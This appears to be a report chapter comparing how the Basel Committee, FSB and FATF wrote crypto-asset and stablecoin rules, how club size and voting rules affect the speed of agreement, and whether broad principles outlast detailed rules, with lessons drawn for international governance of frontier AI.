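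A crypto-asset is a private digital asset that depends on cryptography and a distributed ledger, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Bitcoin is the best-known example. A stablecoin is a crypto-asset whose issuer tries to hold its price steady, usually at one US dollar. A permissionless blockchain, such as Bitcoin's or Ethereum's, is a distributed ledger that anyone can use and help run without approval.

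Crypto-assets and stablecoins offer the closest test in finance of consensus standards against a fast-moving technology. The stablecoins in circulation were worth roughly $5 billion at the end of 2019 and roughly $140 billion three years later. Their value doubled about every seven and a half months, close to the slower of the two doubling times for AI. The comparison is loose, because a larger quantity of the same coins does not make a rule obsolete the way a new AI ability can.

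### From a warning to a standard

The Basel Committee's *Statement on crypto-assets* (2019) was a newsletter, not a standard. At the time, the market was small and banks had "very limited direct exposures", but the committee still expected any bank entering the market to study the risks first and have the expertise to judge them. It also expected the bank to involve senior managers, disclose any material holdings and tell its supervisor about its plans. None of these expectations depended on a particular coin or technology, and the committee still lists the statement as current. The committee promised to clarify the question of capital "in due course".

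| Step | Date | Months after the first statement |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on crypto-assets | March 2019 | 0 |
| Discussion paper | December 2019 | 9 |
| First consultation | June 2021 | 27 |
| Second consultation | June 2022 | 39 |
| Standard adopted | December 2022 | 45 |
| Original due date | January 2025 | 70 |
| Revised due date | January 2026 | 82 |

Negotiations took three years from the discussion paper, or 18 months from the first consultation, both well below the five years of Basel II. But the committee adopted the first part of Basel III, a far larger package, only 27 months after Lehman's failure. No public rescue of banks forced members to hurry on crypto, and the pandemic probably took up much of their attention in 2020.

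The long gap was at the start. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) describes the changes between the two consultations as modest, but one of them mattered for the timetable. According to the Basel Committee, the second paper was the first to include the full wording of a new chapter for its rulebook. Once members had that wording, they agreed on the final version in less than six months.

### What the standard requires

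Under the Basel Committee's *Prudential treatment of cryptoasset exposures* (2022), a bank sorts its crypto-assets into two groups and keeps checking that each asset is in the right one. Group 1 contains ordinary assets recorded on a distributed ledger, such as a tokenised bond, and stablecoins with an effective way of keeping their value stable. The bank needs the same capital for these as for the underlying asset. Group 2 contains everything else, including bitcoin and any stablecoin that fails one or more of the Group 1 conditions.

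To belong in Group 1, an asset must meet four conditions. It must be a traditional asset in digital form or have a reliable link to one. Its owner's rights must be clear and enforceable. The network must not create material risks, and the bank must be able to trace all transactions and participants. Finally, the firms that store, transfer or redeem the asset must be supervised or follow suitable risk management standards.

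The Basel Committee's *Cryptoasset exposures* (2026), the version in effect since January, sets detailed tests for stablecoins. An issuer must be able to pay holders back within five calendar days, even in a crisis. It must publish the value of its reserves every day and their composition every week, and have an outside auditor check them every year. Coins that rely on a computer protocol to expand or shrink their supply cannot qualify. TerraUSD, a coin of that kind, lost almost all its value in May 2022, seven months before the committee adopted the standard.

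The highest charge is for Group 2b, the part of Group 2 for which a bank gets no credit for hedging. It has a risk weight of 1,250%. For a $100 holding, the calculation is:

$100 × 1,250% = $1,250 of risk-weighted assets

$1,250 × 8% = $100 of capital

The bank therefore needs a dollar of capital for every dollar of crypto it holds, as Clifford Chance's *Banks exposure to crypto* (2022) explains. A $100 loan to a company with a 100% weight needs $8 of capital. With the Basel III buffer of 2.5%, $100 of crypto needs $131.25, more than the bank could lose if the coin became worthless.

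A hedge does not reduce this charge. If a bank owns $100 of a coin and has sold $80 of it short, a trade that gains if the price falls, it still needs $100 of capital. This is because the weight applies to the larger of the two positions, according to svlaw.at's *Basel Committee finalizes prudential standard for treatment of banks exposures to cryptoassets*. Coins that meet tests of size and trading volume go into Group 2a, where a hedge can reduce the charge to a limited degree.

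The standard also limits a bank's Group 2 holdings, which should generally stay below 1% of its tier 1 capital and must not exceed 2%. For a bank with $10 billion of tier 1 capital, those limits are $100 million and $200 million. If the bank held $150 million, the strict Group 2b treatment would apply to the $50 million above the first limit. If it held more than $200 million, that treatment would apply to all its Group 2 holdings.

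### Late concessions and open questions

Banks won several changes in the last six months of the talks. The June 2022 draft had included a fixed charge of 2.5% of a Group 1 holding's value to cover weaknesses in the underlying technology. The committee replaced it with a charge that national authorities can impose when they observe a weakness. Banks no longer needed a supervisor's approval before classifying an asset, although a supervisor could overrule them afterwards. The committee also confirmed that assets a bank holds for customers are exempt from the ordinary capital charges, and it agreed to measure Group 2 holdings in a way that does not penalise hedging. Finally, it softened the penalty for banks whose Group 2 holdings exceed 1% of tier 1 capital. The draft would have applied the strict Group 2b treatment to all of those holdings, but the final text does so only above a new 2% limit.

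The rules for stablecoins became stricter in one respect. The committee required the issuer of every Group 1 stablecoin to be under prudential supervision, with capital and liquidity requirements set by a supervisor. The June draft had offered this as a possible alternative to tests of the coin itself. But the committee dropped a statistical test of how closely a coin's market price follows its promised value, because it had not yet found a reliable test.

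The committee said the standard would probably need further refinements because the market was changing quickly, and it listed five matters to keep under review, including the 1% and 2% limits and the missing statistical test. This was a sensible way to regulate a young technology by Collingridge's test, but members had set no date for the corrections.

### The dispute over permissionless blockchains

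Permissionless blockchains were also on the review list. The committee doubted that an asset on such a network could ever meet the conditions for Group 1, but left the question open in December 2022 and revisited it in a consultation a year later. According to the committee's reasoning, quoted by Ledger Insights, a news site on blockchains in finance, these networks rely on outside parties for basic operations, and a bank has little ability to investigate those parties or prevent a disruption. The committee also saw problems with money laundering, privacy and the point at which a payment becomes final. It acknowledged that technical solutions "may develop rapidly" but proposed no change.

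In July 2024, about a year and a half before the revised due date, the Basel Committee published the *Cryptoasset standard amendments*, which tightened some wording and moved the disclosure rules to another chapter. Stablecoins and securities on permissionless networks stayed in Group 2. Ledger Insights expected this to keep banks out of major projects on public blockchains because of the prohibitive capital cost. A bank needs $8 of capital to hold a $100 tokenised company bond in Group 1 if the company has a 100% risk weight. If the issuer put the same bond on Ethereum and it fell into Group 2b, the bank would need $100, even though the company would be no more likely to default.

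This distinction became harder to defend as the market developed. The largest dollar stablecoins run on permissionless networks. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) reported in November 2026 that tokenised bonds and money market funds were gaining commercial adoption, and that firms were designing some share-linked tokens for permissionless trading. The committee had treated a feature of the technology as a sign of risk before anyone knew which kind of network issuers would choose.

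In August 2025 eight trade associations asked the committee to pause the standard, calling its capital requirements "excessively conservative and overly punitive" (MLex, *Rethink crypto rules, global trade groups urge Basel Committee*, 2025). *Trade Groups Press Basel Committee to Rework Cryptoasset Standards* adds that they wanted to end the distinction between permissioned and permissionless networks, and argued that the rules could drive crypto business out of banks. Their members would profit from lower requirements, but their complaint about the network distinction has some merit. As the bond example shows, two assets with the same borrower can have very different capital charges.

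### How American law overtook the standard

The United States changed course before the standard was due. In spring 2025, the federal banking agencies withdrew guidance that had required banks to notify them or obtain their consent before starting crypto business. On 18 July, President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins. An issuer must hold at least one dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar safe assets for every dollar of coins, and cannot pay interest to holders. The Act takes effect no later than January 2027.

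Like the Basel conditions, the Act requires safe reserves. It also requires American regulators to set capital and liquidity rules for issuers, which could help a coin to qualify for Group 1. However, the Act does not penalise permissionless networks. An American company could therefore issue a fully reserved dollar coin on such a network under federal supervision, and a bank that held $100 of it might still need $100 of capital under the Basel standard. The two do not formally conflict, because the Act does not set banks' capital requirements for the coins they hold. But it would be awkward for American regulators to license a coin as safe for the public and then treat it like bitcoin when setting those requirements.

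Press reports in the autumn of 2025 said American and British authorities were unwilling to apply the standard as written. Their reluctance gave other countries a reason to wait, as it had with the market risk reforms. The committee had already postponed the standard by a year in May 2024.

The Basel Committee's RCAP monitoring shows that only two of its 27 member jurisdictions adopted the standard in the year to the end of September 2025, though others had done so earlier. On 19 November 2025, six weeks before the due date, the Basel Committee (2025) agreed to speed up a review of parts of the text, which gave members that had not yet adopted the standard more reason to wait. The review was still under way on the due date.

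### An expedited review

The review has moved slowly for one that the committee calls expedited. The Basel Committee (2026) discussed its progress in February 2026, and GHOS endorsed the review on 9 March, citing recent developments in the crypto market. In May the Basel Committee (2026) again noted its progress and promised an update later in the year. Mondaq (2026) reports that, at a meeting at the end of September, members expected to give that update by the end of 2026. The review was still under way when the committee met on 18 November.

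The review of the G-SIB scoring method, which GHOS endorsed on the same day in March, had reached consultation by October. But it concerned a much narrower question, mainly how to treat banks' cross-border business within the European banking union. On crypto, members must decide whether banks should hold stablecoins on public networks at all, a question the United States has already settled in its own law.

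If the committee published a full proposal on the last day of 2026 and allowed the usual 90 days for comments, the comment period would close at the end of March 2027, more than 16 months after members agreed to hurry. Members would then still have to adopt the text and write it into national rules. CafeF's *Ủy ban Basel lưu ý một số rủi ro* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the November meeting, says that Erik Thedéen, the committee's chair, wants its working methods to allow timely responses. Early in 2027, GHOS is to consider the committee's priorities for 2027 and 2028.

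### Libra and the FSB

The FSB wrote its first stablecoin rules in response to Libra, a coin that Facebook announced in June 2019. Facebook wanted to back Libra with a basket of currencies and offer it to its users around the world. Finance ministers and central banks feared that a private currency could spread across many countries within months, and the G20 asked the FSB to examine the risks.

The FSB consulted on its recommendations in April 2020 and adopted them that October, 16 months after Facebook's announcement. It recommended that authorities regulate stablecoins according to their functions and risks, cooperate across borders and require a clear legal right to redemption. The recommendations contained no numerical capital charge, so members had less to bargain over than in Basel. Each country also kept wide freedom in writing its own rules.

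Libra never launched. Its backers scaled back their plans, renamed it Diem and sold its assets in January 2022. Opposition from national regulators, above all in the United States, probably did more to stop it than the recommendations did. Central banks and ministers objected publicly within weeks of the announcement, and several partners left before the FSB published a draft. Regulators could stop Libra without a new international standard because Facebook was a single identifiable company that needed their cooperation, but they had no similar hold over the many coins that came afterwards.

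The FSB widened its work after TerraUSD collapsed and after the crypto exchange FTX failed in November 2022. In July 2023 it published a framework with revised stablecoin recommendations and new ones for other crypto-asset activities. Some of these addressed needs that FTX had made obvious, such as keeping customers' assets separate from the firm's own. The FSB had begun consulting on the recommendations in October 2022, a month before FTX failed, so regulators again had a draft ready when the crisis came.

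An FSB peer review published in October 2025 found significant gaps and inconsistencies in how countries were carrying out the framework. More countries had completed rules for crypto firms than for stablecoins, although the stablecoin recommendations were older. Firms could operate from places with weak rules, and supervisors in different countries did not cooperate closely enough to track them. The FSB had revised its recommendations within three years of first issuing them, but after five years national rules were still inconsistent. Global stablecoins are also among the FSB's priorities for 2027.

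### The Financial Action Task Force

FATF, an intergovernmental body, agreed on a rule faster than the FSB or the Basel Committee. In October 2018 it stated that its standards covered crypto-assets, and by June 2019, eight months later, it had adopted detailed requirements for the firms that exchange, transfer or store them.

FATF moved quickly mainly because it extended rules that banks already followed. Banks had long had to identify their customers and send names along with wire transfers. Under the new requirement, known as the travel rule, crypto firms must do the same for transfers above $1,000 or €1,000. If a customer of one exchange sends $1,500 of bitcoin to a customer of another, the first exchange must pass on the names of the sender and the recipient. FATF did not have to decide how risky bitcoin was as an investment, as the Basel Committee did for its capital charge.

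Applying the rule took far longer. By April 2025, almost six years after adoption, FATF had assessed 138 jurisdictions against its crypto standard and rated only 40 "largely compliant", up from 32 a year earlier. At eight more a year, the remaining 98 would need over 12 years, though the pace could easily change. FATF has more power to press countries than the Basel Committee, because it publishes lists of those with weak controls, and banks elsewhere may then be wary of doing business with them.

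Some of the delay is technical, because exchanges needed a secure way to send each other customers' names and blockchains didn't provide one. The travel rule also works only if the firms at both ends of a transfer follow it. Exchanges in countries that adopted the rule early often had to deal with foreign exchanges that could not send or receive the required data. Early adopters therefore took on the burden of the rule without its full benefit, which gave other countries another reason to wait.

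| Rule | First formal step | Agreement | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF crypto standard | October 2018 | June 2019 | Country by country |
| Basel crypto standard | December 2019 | December 2022 | Due January 2026 |
| EU regulation on crypto-asset markets | September 2020 | May 2023 | Fully from December 2024 |
| GENIUS Act | February 2025 | July 2025 | By January 2027 |

### Did caution protect banks, or did delay cost influence?

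Defenders of the committee can point out that banks came through the crypto crashes of 2022 without large losses on their own holdings. Most banks have little reason to buy bitcoin when they may have to hold a dollar of capital for each dollar of it. Defenders can therefore argue that a slow, strict standard was right, because the committee kept a volatile asset away from depositors while it learned more.

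But banks' holdings were small long before the standard applied. The committee called them very limited in March 2019, before it had proposed any charge. A committee survey published in September 2022 put them at about 0.01% of the total exposures of the banks it covered. *Prudential treatment of cryptoasset exposures*, a summary published by the Financial Stability Institute in May 2023, still called them limited, more than two and a half years before the standard was eventually due to apply. Holdings were therefore not small because the standard was in force. The proposals may have discouraged banks, since the committee had put forward the 1,250% weight in 2021, but banks also had their own doubts and, in some countries, wary supervisors.

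Capital charges on holdings also covered only one way crypto could hurt a bank. Silvergate and Signature, two American banks with many crypto firms among their depositors, closed in March 2023 after customers withdrew money quickly. Higher capital charges on bitcoin would not have prevented those withdrawals. Problems at a bank could also hurt crypto. The stablecoin USDC briefly fell well below one dollar that same month because its issuer kept part of the reserves at Silicon Valley Bank.

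Critics see the same history as a failure of speed. While the committee revised its text, the European Union and the United States passed their own laws, and the committee is now adjusting its standard to a market those laws helped to shape. The dates only partly support this criticism. The GENIUS Act took less than six months from the first Senate bill, but Congress had been debating stablecoins since at least 2022. The EU needed more than four years to go from proposal to full application, and it is already reviewing its law. According to Mondaq, the EU's securities regulator has asked for clearer rules on lending and on services that claim to have no central operator. Britain's new regime for crypto firms does not take effect until 25 October 2027.

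National legislatures were therefore not much faster than the Basel Committee, but they could make decisions that the committee could not. Congress needed a majority to accept dollar coins on public networks, without having to persuade regulators in Frankfurt or Tokyo. The committee needed agreement from members with opposing aims. Some wanted to encourage stablecoins, while others feared that dollar coins would weaken their own currencies, and more meetings might not have settled that disagreement.

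The delay seems to have done little damage to banks so far, mainly because they held so little crypto, but it did more damage to the committee's influence. The committee's standard might have guided national laws if members had put it into force in 2023 or 2024, before the United States changed its policy. Now the countries that adopted it on time may have to rewrite their rules, while those that waited can move straight to the new version.

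## Do larger clubs agree more slowly?

A larger club can be slower to agree, but there is only weak evidence that size itself causes the delay. Each new member of a consensus body could object, but whether it does depends on how much its interests differ from the other members'. The Basel Committee grew from 13 countries to 27 jurisdictions in 2009 and then agreed the first part of Basel III much faster than the smaller committee had agreed Basel II. Studies of the European Union have produced conflicting results on whether enlargement slowed its law-making. A study of Internet standards found that commercial rivalry added about eight months to a typical negotiation.

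### The cost of one more consent

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the classic argument in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which weighs two kinds of costs against each other. Decision costs are the time and effort people spend winning each other's consent. External costs are the losses a decision imposes on people who did not agree to it. If a rule requires more consents, external costs fall because the group can outvote fewer members. Decision costs rise, most steeply near unanimity, when each of the last few members can hold out for a better deal.

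The voting rule therefore affects how much size matters. When a club grows from 13 members to 28, a simple majority rises from 7 votes to 15, so supporters of a text need eight more members to agree. Under consensus, they need 15 more.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the odds could worsen. Suppose each of n members accepts a draft with probability p, whatever the others do:

Chance that all members accept = p^n

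If each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a draft and all must accept, a club of 13 accepts it 51% of the time (0.95^13) and a club of 28 accepts it 24% of the time (0.95^28). If every rejected draft led to a new one with the same odds, the smaller club would need about two drafts on average and the larger one about four. For the larger club to match the smaller one's odds, each of its members would need about a 97.6% chance of accepting.

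*Gridlock after Enlargement?*, a conference paper by Hertz and Leuffen (2009), describes voting power theory's related prediction that a group passes fewer laws when a smaller share of the possible combinations of votes would carry a proposal.

### Why members do not decide independently

In practice, members talk to each other, and drafters change a text until the doubters can accept it. Members also share interests. After the EU's eastern enlargement, the twelve new member states took similar positions on 79 of 115 disputed questions for which enough of their views are on record. If 28 members formed five blocs that each decided as one, with the same 95% chance of accepting, the club would accept a draft 77% of the time, more often than 13 members who decide separately.

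A single opponent can have the reverse effect. If one member of the club of 13 had only a 50% chance of accepting, the chance of agreement would fall from 51% to 27%, almost as much as if 15 well-disposed members had joined.

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose consent a change requires. He argues that the distance between veto players' preferences matters more than their number. A new veto player whose views lie within the existing range makes no difference, because any change the others accept will suit the newcomer too.

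Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, illustrate the idea with seven governments at positions 1 to 7 on a line. Under unanimity, no change is possible if current policy lies anywhere between 1 and 7, since any move would make at least one government worse off. If five of the seven votes are enough, only policies between 3 and 5 are stuck. Under unanimity, adding an eighth government at position 4 would leave the stuck range at 1 to 7, but adding it at position 10 would extend the range to 10.

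The model shows whether a group can agree, but not how long agreement will take. Schulz and König add the assumption that a wider range slows decisions, because members who want a change must then spend time persuading the others, offering them favours or combining several issues in one bargain.

### Internet standards and commercial rivalry

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers communicate over the Internet. *Delay and de jure standardization* (Simcoe 2006) reports that its first meeting, in 1986, drew 21 people, and that by 2001 meetings regularly drew more than 2,000. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus", which requires well over half of the active participants to agree, but not all of them. Each group's chair judges when the group has reached rough consensus.

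The IETF also became more commercial as it grew. The private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, tried to isolate the effect of this change with data on 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups. He compared the two kinds of document the groups publish, which go through the same publication process. Standards tell companies how to build their products, so a firm whose design becomes the standard can profit while its rivals pay to redesign theirs. The other documents offer information or experimental ideas without the IETF's endorsement, so nobody has much reason to block them.

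Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595. In Simcoe's main estimate, each one-point increase in the private-sector share of a working group's participants added 7.8 days to the time for a standard, relative to the other documents. Over the whole 30-point rise, that comes to about 234 days, or almost eight months. The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when he compared documents within the same working group, and rose to 12.3 when he accounted for the fact that authors may have moved controversial drafts out of the standards process.

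The delays were longest for software close to the user, where innovation was fastest and new standards threatened existing products. Standards with academic or non-profit authors were also delayed an extra three to six months. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to trade. A large company can give way on one standard in return for support on another, but a professor who works on a single standard cannot.

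Simcoe's results do not rule out size as a cause of the slowdown. The average time rose by 49 days a year for standards, but also by 31 days a year for documents that nobody had much reason to fight over. Larger meetings and heavier workloads may have slowed everything, with rivalry adding a further delay to standards. In his theoretical model, adding members could lengthen or shorten delays. With four competing designs, each sponsor starts with a 25% chance of winning, but with 20 the chance is only 5%, so each has less to gain from holding out.

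### European laws before and after enlargement

The EU has enlarged several times since 1973, which gives researchers a long record to study. Most of its laws start with a proposal from the European Commission and need the approval of the Council, where national ministers meet. The Council decides some matters unanimously and others by qualified majority, which for decades meant about five-sevenths of the votes, weighted roughly by country size.

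In the earliest evidence, delay did not simply rise with membership. Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the European Community in 1973, taking it from six members to nine. Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999) examined 1,262 directives that the Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995. The median wait for adoption fell from 1,177 days to 236 between 1974 and 1978, while the Council kept adopting about 40 directives a year. Delays grew again from 1979, two years before Greece became the tenth member.

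Voting rules had a clearer effect. Schulz and König studied every binding law that the Commission proposed between 1984 and 1994 (5,183 proposals, according to König 2008). Decisions came faster under majority voting and slower when the European Parliament took part. These two factors had by far the largest effects of any they tested. The result for Parliament is consistent with Tsebelis's theory, because although Parliament added only one participant, Schulz and König expected its views on European integration to lie outside the range of the governments' views.

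Studies of enlargement itself reach opposite conclusions. Golub (2007) found serious errors of method in four earlier studies of decision speed and fitted a new model to his own data. He concluded that enlargement had sped up decisions on the most important types of law, while extreme differences in preferences had slowed them. Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too big to run?*, analysed all directives, regulations and decisions proposed between 1976 and 2006 and concluded that enlargement had slowed decisions. They argue that a larger group is harder to organise. Their method estimates how each factor changes the chance that a pending proposal will pass at a given moment, and it allows the factors to change while the proposal is waiting. A law proposed in 2003 and adopted in 2005, for instance, began with 15 member states and ended with 25.

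The EU adopted directives faster after its 2004 enlargement, which many people had feared would paralyse it. Of the directives proposed after the enlargement, Parliament and the Council adopted more than 60% within two years, compared with slightly under half of those proposed in the ten years before. Part of the improvement probably came from the two institutions settling more laws early in the procedure, so it does not show that adding ten members made the EU faster.

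*Business as usual* (2008) counted laws instead of measuring how quickly they passed, and found no significant fall in their number as the group grew. It did find short-term rises and falls around enlargements, partly because existing members changed their behaviour in anticipation of the newcomers. It also explains that new members usually bring new preferences, so size and disagreement increase together and it is hard to tell from the data which one caused a delay.

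The European evidence is also an imperfect guide to bodies that decide by consensus, because admitting a new member slows the Council less when the others can outvote it. The Swedish research institute SIEPS (2025) expects further enlargement to increase the pressure to give up unanimity where it remains, but thinks large states would have to offer smaller ones something in return. The Basel Committee would face a similar problem if it wanted to adopt majority voting, because its members would have to approve the change by consensus.

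### The Basel Committee before and after 2009

Until 2009 the committee had 13 member countries, all wealthy and ten of them European. That year, after G20 leaders called for wider membership, it admitted 14 more jurisdictions, including Brazil, China and India. The EU later became a member in its own right, which brought the total to 28.

| Standard | Member jurisdictions | Negotiation time |
|---|---|---|
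| Basel I | 12 | 7 months |
| Basel II | 12, then 13 from 2001 | 5 years |
| Basel III, first part | 27 | 12 months |
| Market risk rules, including the 2019 revision | 27, then 28 | Almost 7 years |
| Crypto-asset standard | 28 | 3 years |

The larger committee agreed on the first part of Basel III in a fifth of the time Basel II took, whereas it should have taken longer if size were the main cause of delay. But the 2008 crisis gave members a strong reason to hurry, and the new text mostly raised existing requirements without changing the risk weights. The comparison therefore cannot show that the larger committee would have been as fast in an ordinary year.

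Comparing standards from a committee of about the same size is more useful. Basel II took more than eight times as long as Basel I, although only one country had joined in between. The larger committee spent 12 months on the first part of Basel III and almost seven years on the market risk rules. Five standards are too few for a statistical test, but size cannot explain these differences. The subject and the stakes for each country's banks varied much more than the membership did.

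The committee's effective size may also have grown less than its formal size. Ortino argues that the standards primarily suit the advanced economies of the committee's "real rule-making members". The newcomers had little reason to fight over the text if they had little influence over it or if their banks could easily meet the standards. Counting countries can also understate the number of objectors. The United States was one member country during the Basel II talks, but its four banking agencies publicly disagreed with each other.

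Members can also agree in Basel and resist later. Quaglia (2022), in *The non-reversal of delegation in international standard-setting in finance*, used interviews with officials and bankers to study how EU politicians control what the committee does in their name. The politicians never tried to withdraw from the arrangement, and preferred weaker methods such as partial or delayed compliance. A government that can still delay a rule at home has less need to block it abroad. This may help a large committee agree quickly, but some of the time saved may be lost later in transposing the rules into domestic law.

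### What a larger club can gain

A country that helps to write a rule can remove the parts that would be hardest to apply at home. Its regulators also learn the text in advance and have a reputation to protect. Outsiders lack these advantages. Ortino expects countries without a seat in Basel, especially poorer ones, to apply its standards half-heartedly, partly because the burdens of full adoption can outweigh the benefits for them.

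The Financial Action Task Force is a possible example. It has about 40 members and agreed its crypto rules quickly. But most of the 138 jurisdictions it had assessed by 2025 had no seat of their own at the time, and only 40 of the 138 were largely compliant. Exclusion cannot explain all of the low compliance, because the rules were also hard to apply and some countries had few resources to enforce them.

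Wider membership could therefore shorten the total time to implementation even if it lengthened the talks. Suppose a small club agrees a rule in one year but outsiders take five more years to adopt it. A larger club that needs two years to agree and three to adopt would finish a year earlier.

Helping to write a standard doesn't guarantee that a country will adopt it, though. The United States has belonged to the Basel Committee since its foundation and still had no final rule for the last part of Basel III in early December 2026. Participation probably helps more when a country stays out because it doesn't understand or trust a rule than when it understands the rule and expects its own banks to lose from it.

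### AI forums of different sizes

Governments have discussed AI in groups of very different sizes, and four of these groups allow a rough comparison. Each group's time runs from the launch or announcement of its effort to its first agreed text.

| Forum | Members | First agreed text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 countries and the EU | Principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, October 2023 | About 5 months |
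| Network of AI safety institutes | 9 countries and the EU | Joint mission statement, November 2024 | 6 months |
| Bletchley summit | 28 countries and the EU | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, November 2023 | About 5 months |
| United Nations | 193 countries | Terms for a scientific panel and a global dialogue, August 2025 | 11 months |

The Bletchley group was about four times as large as the G7 and included two rivals, the United States and China, but it took about the same time to agree. However, its declaration described risks and promised cooperation, while the G7 code listed actions for companies. A government could sign the declaration without asking its developers to change anything, and most signatories had no frontier developer to protect.

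The UN took about twice as long, which is still quick for 193 countries. Its members had to agree only on how two new bodies would work, not on what AI companies must do. They also gave the scientific work to a panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and do not need their governments' consent to a finding. The panel can therefore work as a much smaller group than the UN itself.

The dialogue between the United States and China is the smallest possible club, since only two governments have to agree, but it had produced no draft rule for frontier AI by early December 2026. The two countries' companies compete directly, and each government may fear that limiting its own developers would help the other's.

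A group can avoid this difficulty by leaving a rival out, but its rule will then not cover the rival's companies. The G7 could write its code without persuading China, and Chinese developers had no part in it. In a field with only a few leading developers, excluding one country can leave a large gap in coverage. Bank regulators faced less of this problem in the 1980s because most of the largest international banks came from countries already on the committee.

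Negotiators can also start with a small group and widen it later. In January 1987 the American and British authorities announced a joint proposal on bank capital, and Japan soon joined the talks. By December the Basel Committee had a draft for all its members. The other countries had reason to take part because their banks wanted to keep doing business in New York and London and might have had to meet the joint rule anyway. For frontier AI, the obvious pair to start would be the United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies. But the United States and Britain were allies with similar banking interests, so their example gives little guidance on how quickly two rivals could write a first draft.

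## Do broad principles last longer than detailed rules?

Broad principles usually last longer than detailed rules. The Basel Committee kept its principles on liquidity unchanged for more than 17 years while it rewrote most of its capital rules. But a principle can last simply because it is easy to meet, and what it achieves depends on the supervisor who applies it. The choice is difficult for frontier AI because detailed rules go out of date quickly and few regulators yet have the expertise to apply broad principles.

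A bank is liquid if it can pay its debts when they fall due. A regulator can tell banks to hold adequate liquidity, which is a principle, or set a required ratio, which is a rule. Under the liquidity coverage ratio, a bank that would lose $10 billion in cash in a bad month breaks the rule if it has only $9 billion of liquid assets. Under the principle, a supervisor might accept $9 billion from a bank with loyal depositors and reject $12 billion from one that borrows from a few nervous investors. If customers begin to withdraw money faster than before, regulators have to change the assumptions behind the ratio, but they can leave the principle as it is.

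### The cost of writing and the cost of applying

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) explains the choice between rules and vaguer laws as one of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or supervisor decides what a vaguer law requires afterwards, in each case. Kaplow calls the vaguer kind a "standard", but "principle" is clearer here because most Basel standards are rules in his sense.

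Rules cost more to write, because lawmakers must study the problem and settle the details in advance. Principles cost more to apply, because firms need advice on what the law means and supervisors must judge each case separately. In simplified form:

Total cost = cost of writing + (number of cases × cost per case)

Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $1,000 to apply each time, while a principle costs $1 million to write and $10,000 to apply. After 1,000 cases, each has cost $11 million. The rule is cheaper after that, so rules save money in situations that recur often.

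If the cases keep changing, whether a rule costs less than a principle depends on how many similar cases arise before the rule is obsolete. With 400 cases a year, a rule that lasts ten years costs $14 million in total, compared with $41 million for the principle. If regulators have to rewrite the rule from scratch every year, it costs $104 million over the same period, while the principle still costs $41 million, provided that supervisors can judge new cases as easily as old ones.

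A body that decides by consensus can take a long time to write a detailed rule. Members of the Basel Committee spent years arguing over the numbers in Basel II, and they could have agreed much sooner that banks should hold adequate capital. But some of the time saved would have been lost later, because each country would have had to work out for itself what "adequate" meant, and the answers would have differed.

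*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) explains that a law's level of detail is a separate choice from when its content is decided. The leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets, is a simple rule, and the Basel II formulas are complicated ones, but both set in advance how much capital a bank needs. People who complain that the Basel accords have become too complicated may therefore want simpler rules, which would give supervisors no more discretion than they have now.

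### From 30 pages to 616

The best-known criticism of complicated bank rules comes from two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*. They argue that regulators should rely on a few simple rules, because nobody knows enough about the next crisis to write good complicated ones. They compare this to how a dog catches a frisbee without any physics, by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze roughly constant.

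Basel I was 30 pages long and Basel II was 347. Basel III, in 2010, came to 616 pages, counting the parts of the earlier accords that remained in use. National rules grew even more. American regulators implemented Basel I in 18 pages and British regulators in 13, but by Basel III their rules exceeded 1,000 pages in each country.

The calculations grew more complex than the page count suggests. Basel I had five risk weights, and a banker could work out the capital ratio with pen and paper. Under the later accords, a large bank may have to estimate several million numbers for its models, often from short records. A typical model of credit risk uses 20 to 30 years of data, and a model of market risk may use fewer than five. With so little data, a complicated model tends to fit accidents of the past as if they were lasting patterns, which makes its predictions worse. Haldane and Madouros cite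 a study of investment strategies in which dividing the money equally between all assets did better than a sophisticated method, unless the investor had about 250 years of data.

They then tested the idea on banks. Their first sample was about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 of them failed or needed government help. In this sample, the simple leverage ratio predicted which banks would get into trouble better than the risk-weighted Basel ratio did. The 37 banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors' on average, a statistically significant difference, while their Basel ratios had not differed significantly.

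Among 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed, the risk-weighted ratio by contrast helped to predict failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest two explanations. Small banks may be simple enough for detailed measures to work. Alternatively, the leverage ratio may have been less informative because American banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, which may have encouraged them to hold riskier assets. The second explanation weakens the case for simple rules, since the leverage ratio might also become less informative at large banks once it determined how much capital they had to hold.

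Thomas Hoenig, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reached a similar conclusion about complexity, writing that Basel III "promises precision far beyond what can be achieved" (quoted in Kwak 2012, *Thomas Hoenig Read All of Basel III*). He expected bank directors to leave compliance to technical experts and therefore not understand the rules they had to follow. The consultancy FedFin replied to Haldane that relying on a single capital standard could do harm if capital turned out not to be the main problem.

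A simple rule contains fewer numbers that can go out of date than a detailed one, but consensus bodies still have to renegotiate those it does contain. Principles avoid this renegotiation because they contain no such numbers.

### Principles that have lasted

The Basel Committee's Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision describe what a country needs to supervise banks well, such as an independent supervisor with the power to make banks correct their faults. The committee published them in 1997 and revised them in 2006, 2012 and 2024, about once every nine years. Over the same period, its rules changed more often. It adopted Basel II, the emergency market risk rules of 2009, both parts of Basel III and two versions of the later trading rules. The Core Principles have also become more detailed. Their number rose from 25 to 29 in 2012, and each has a list of criteria that assessors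 check.

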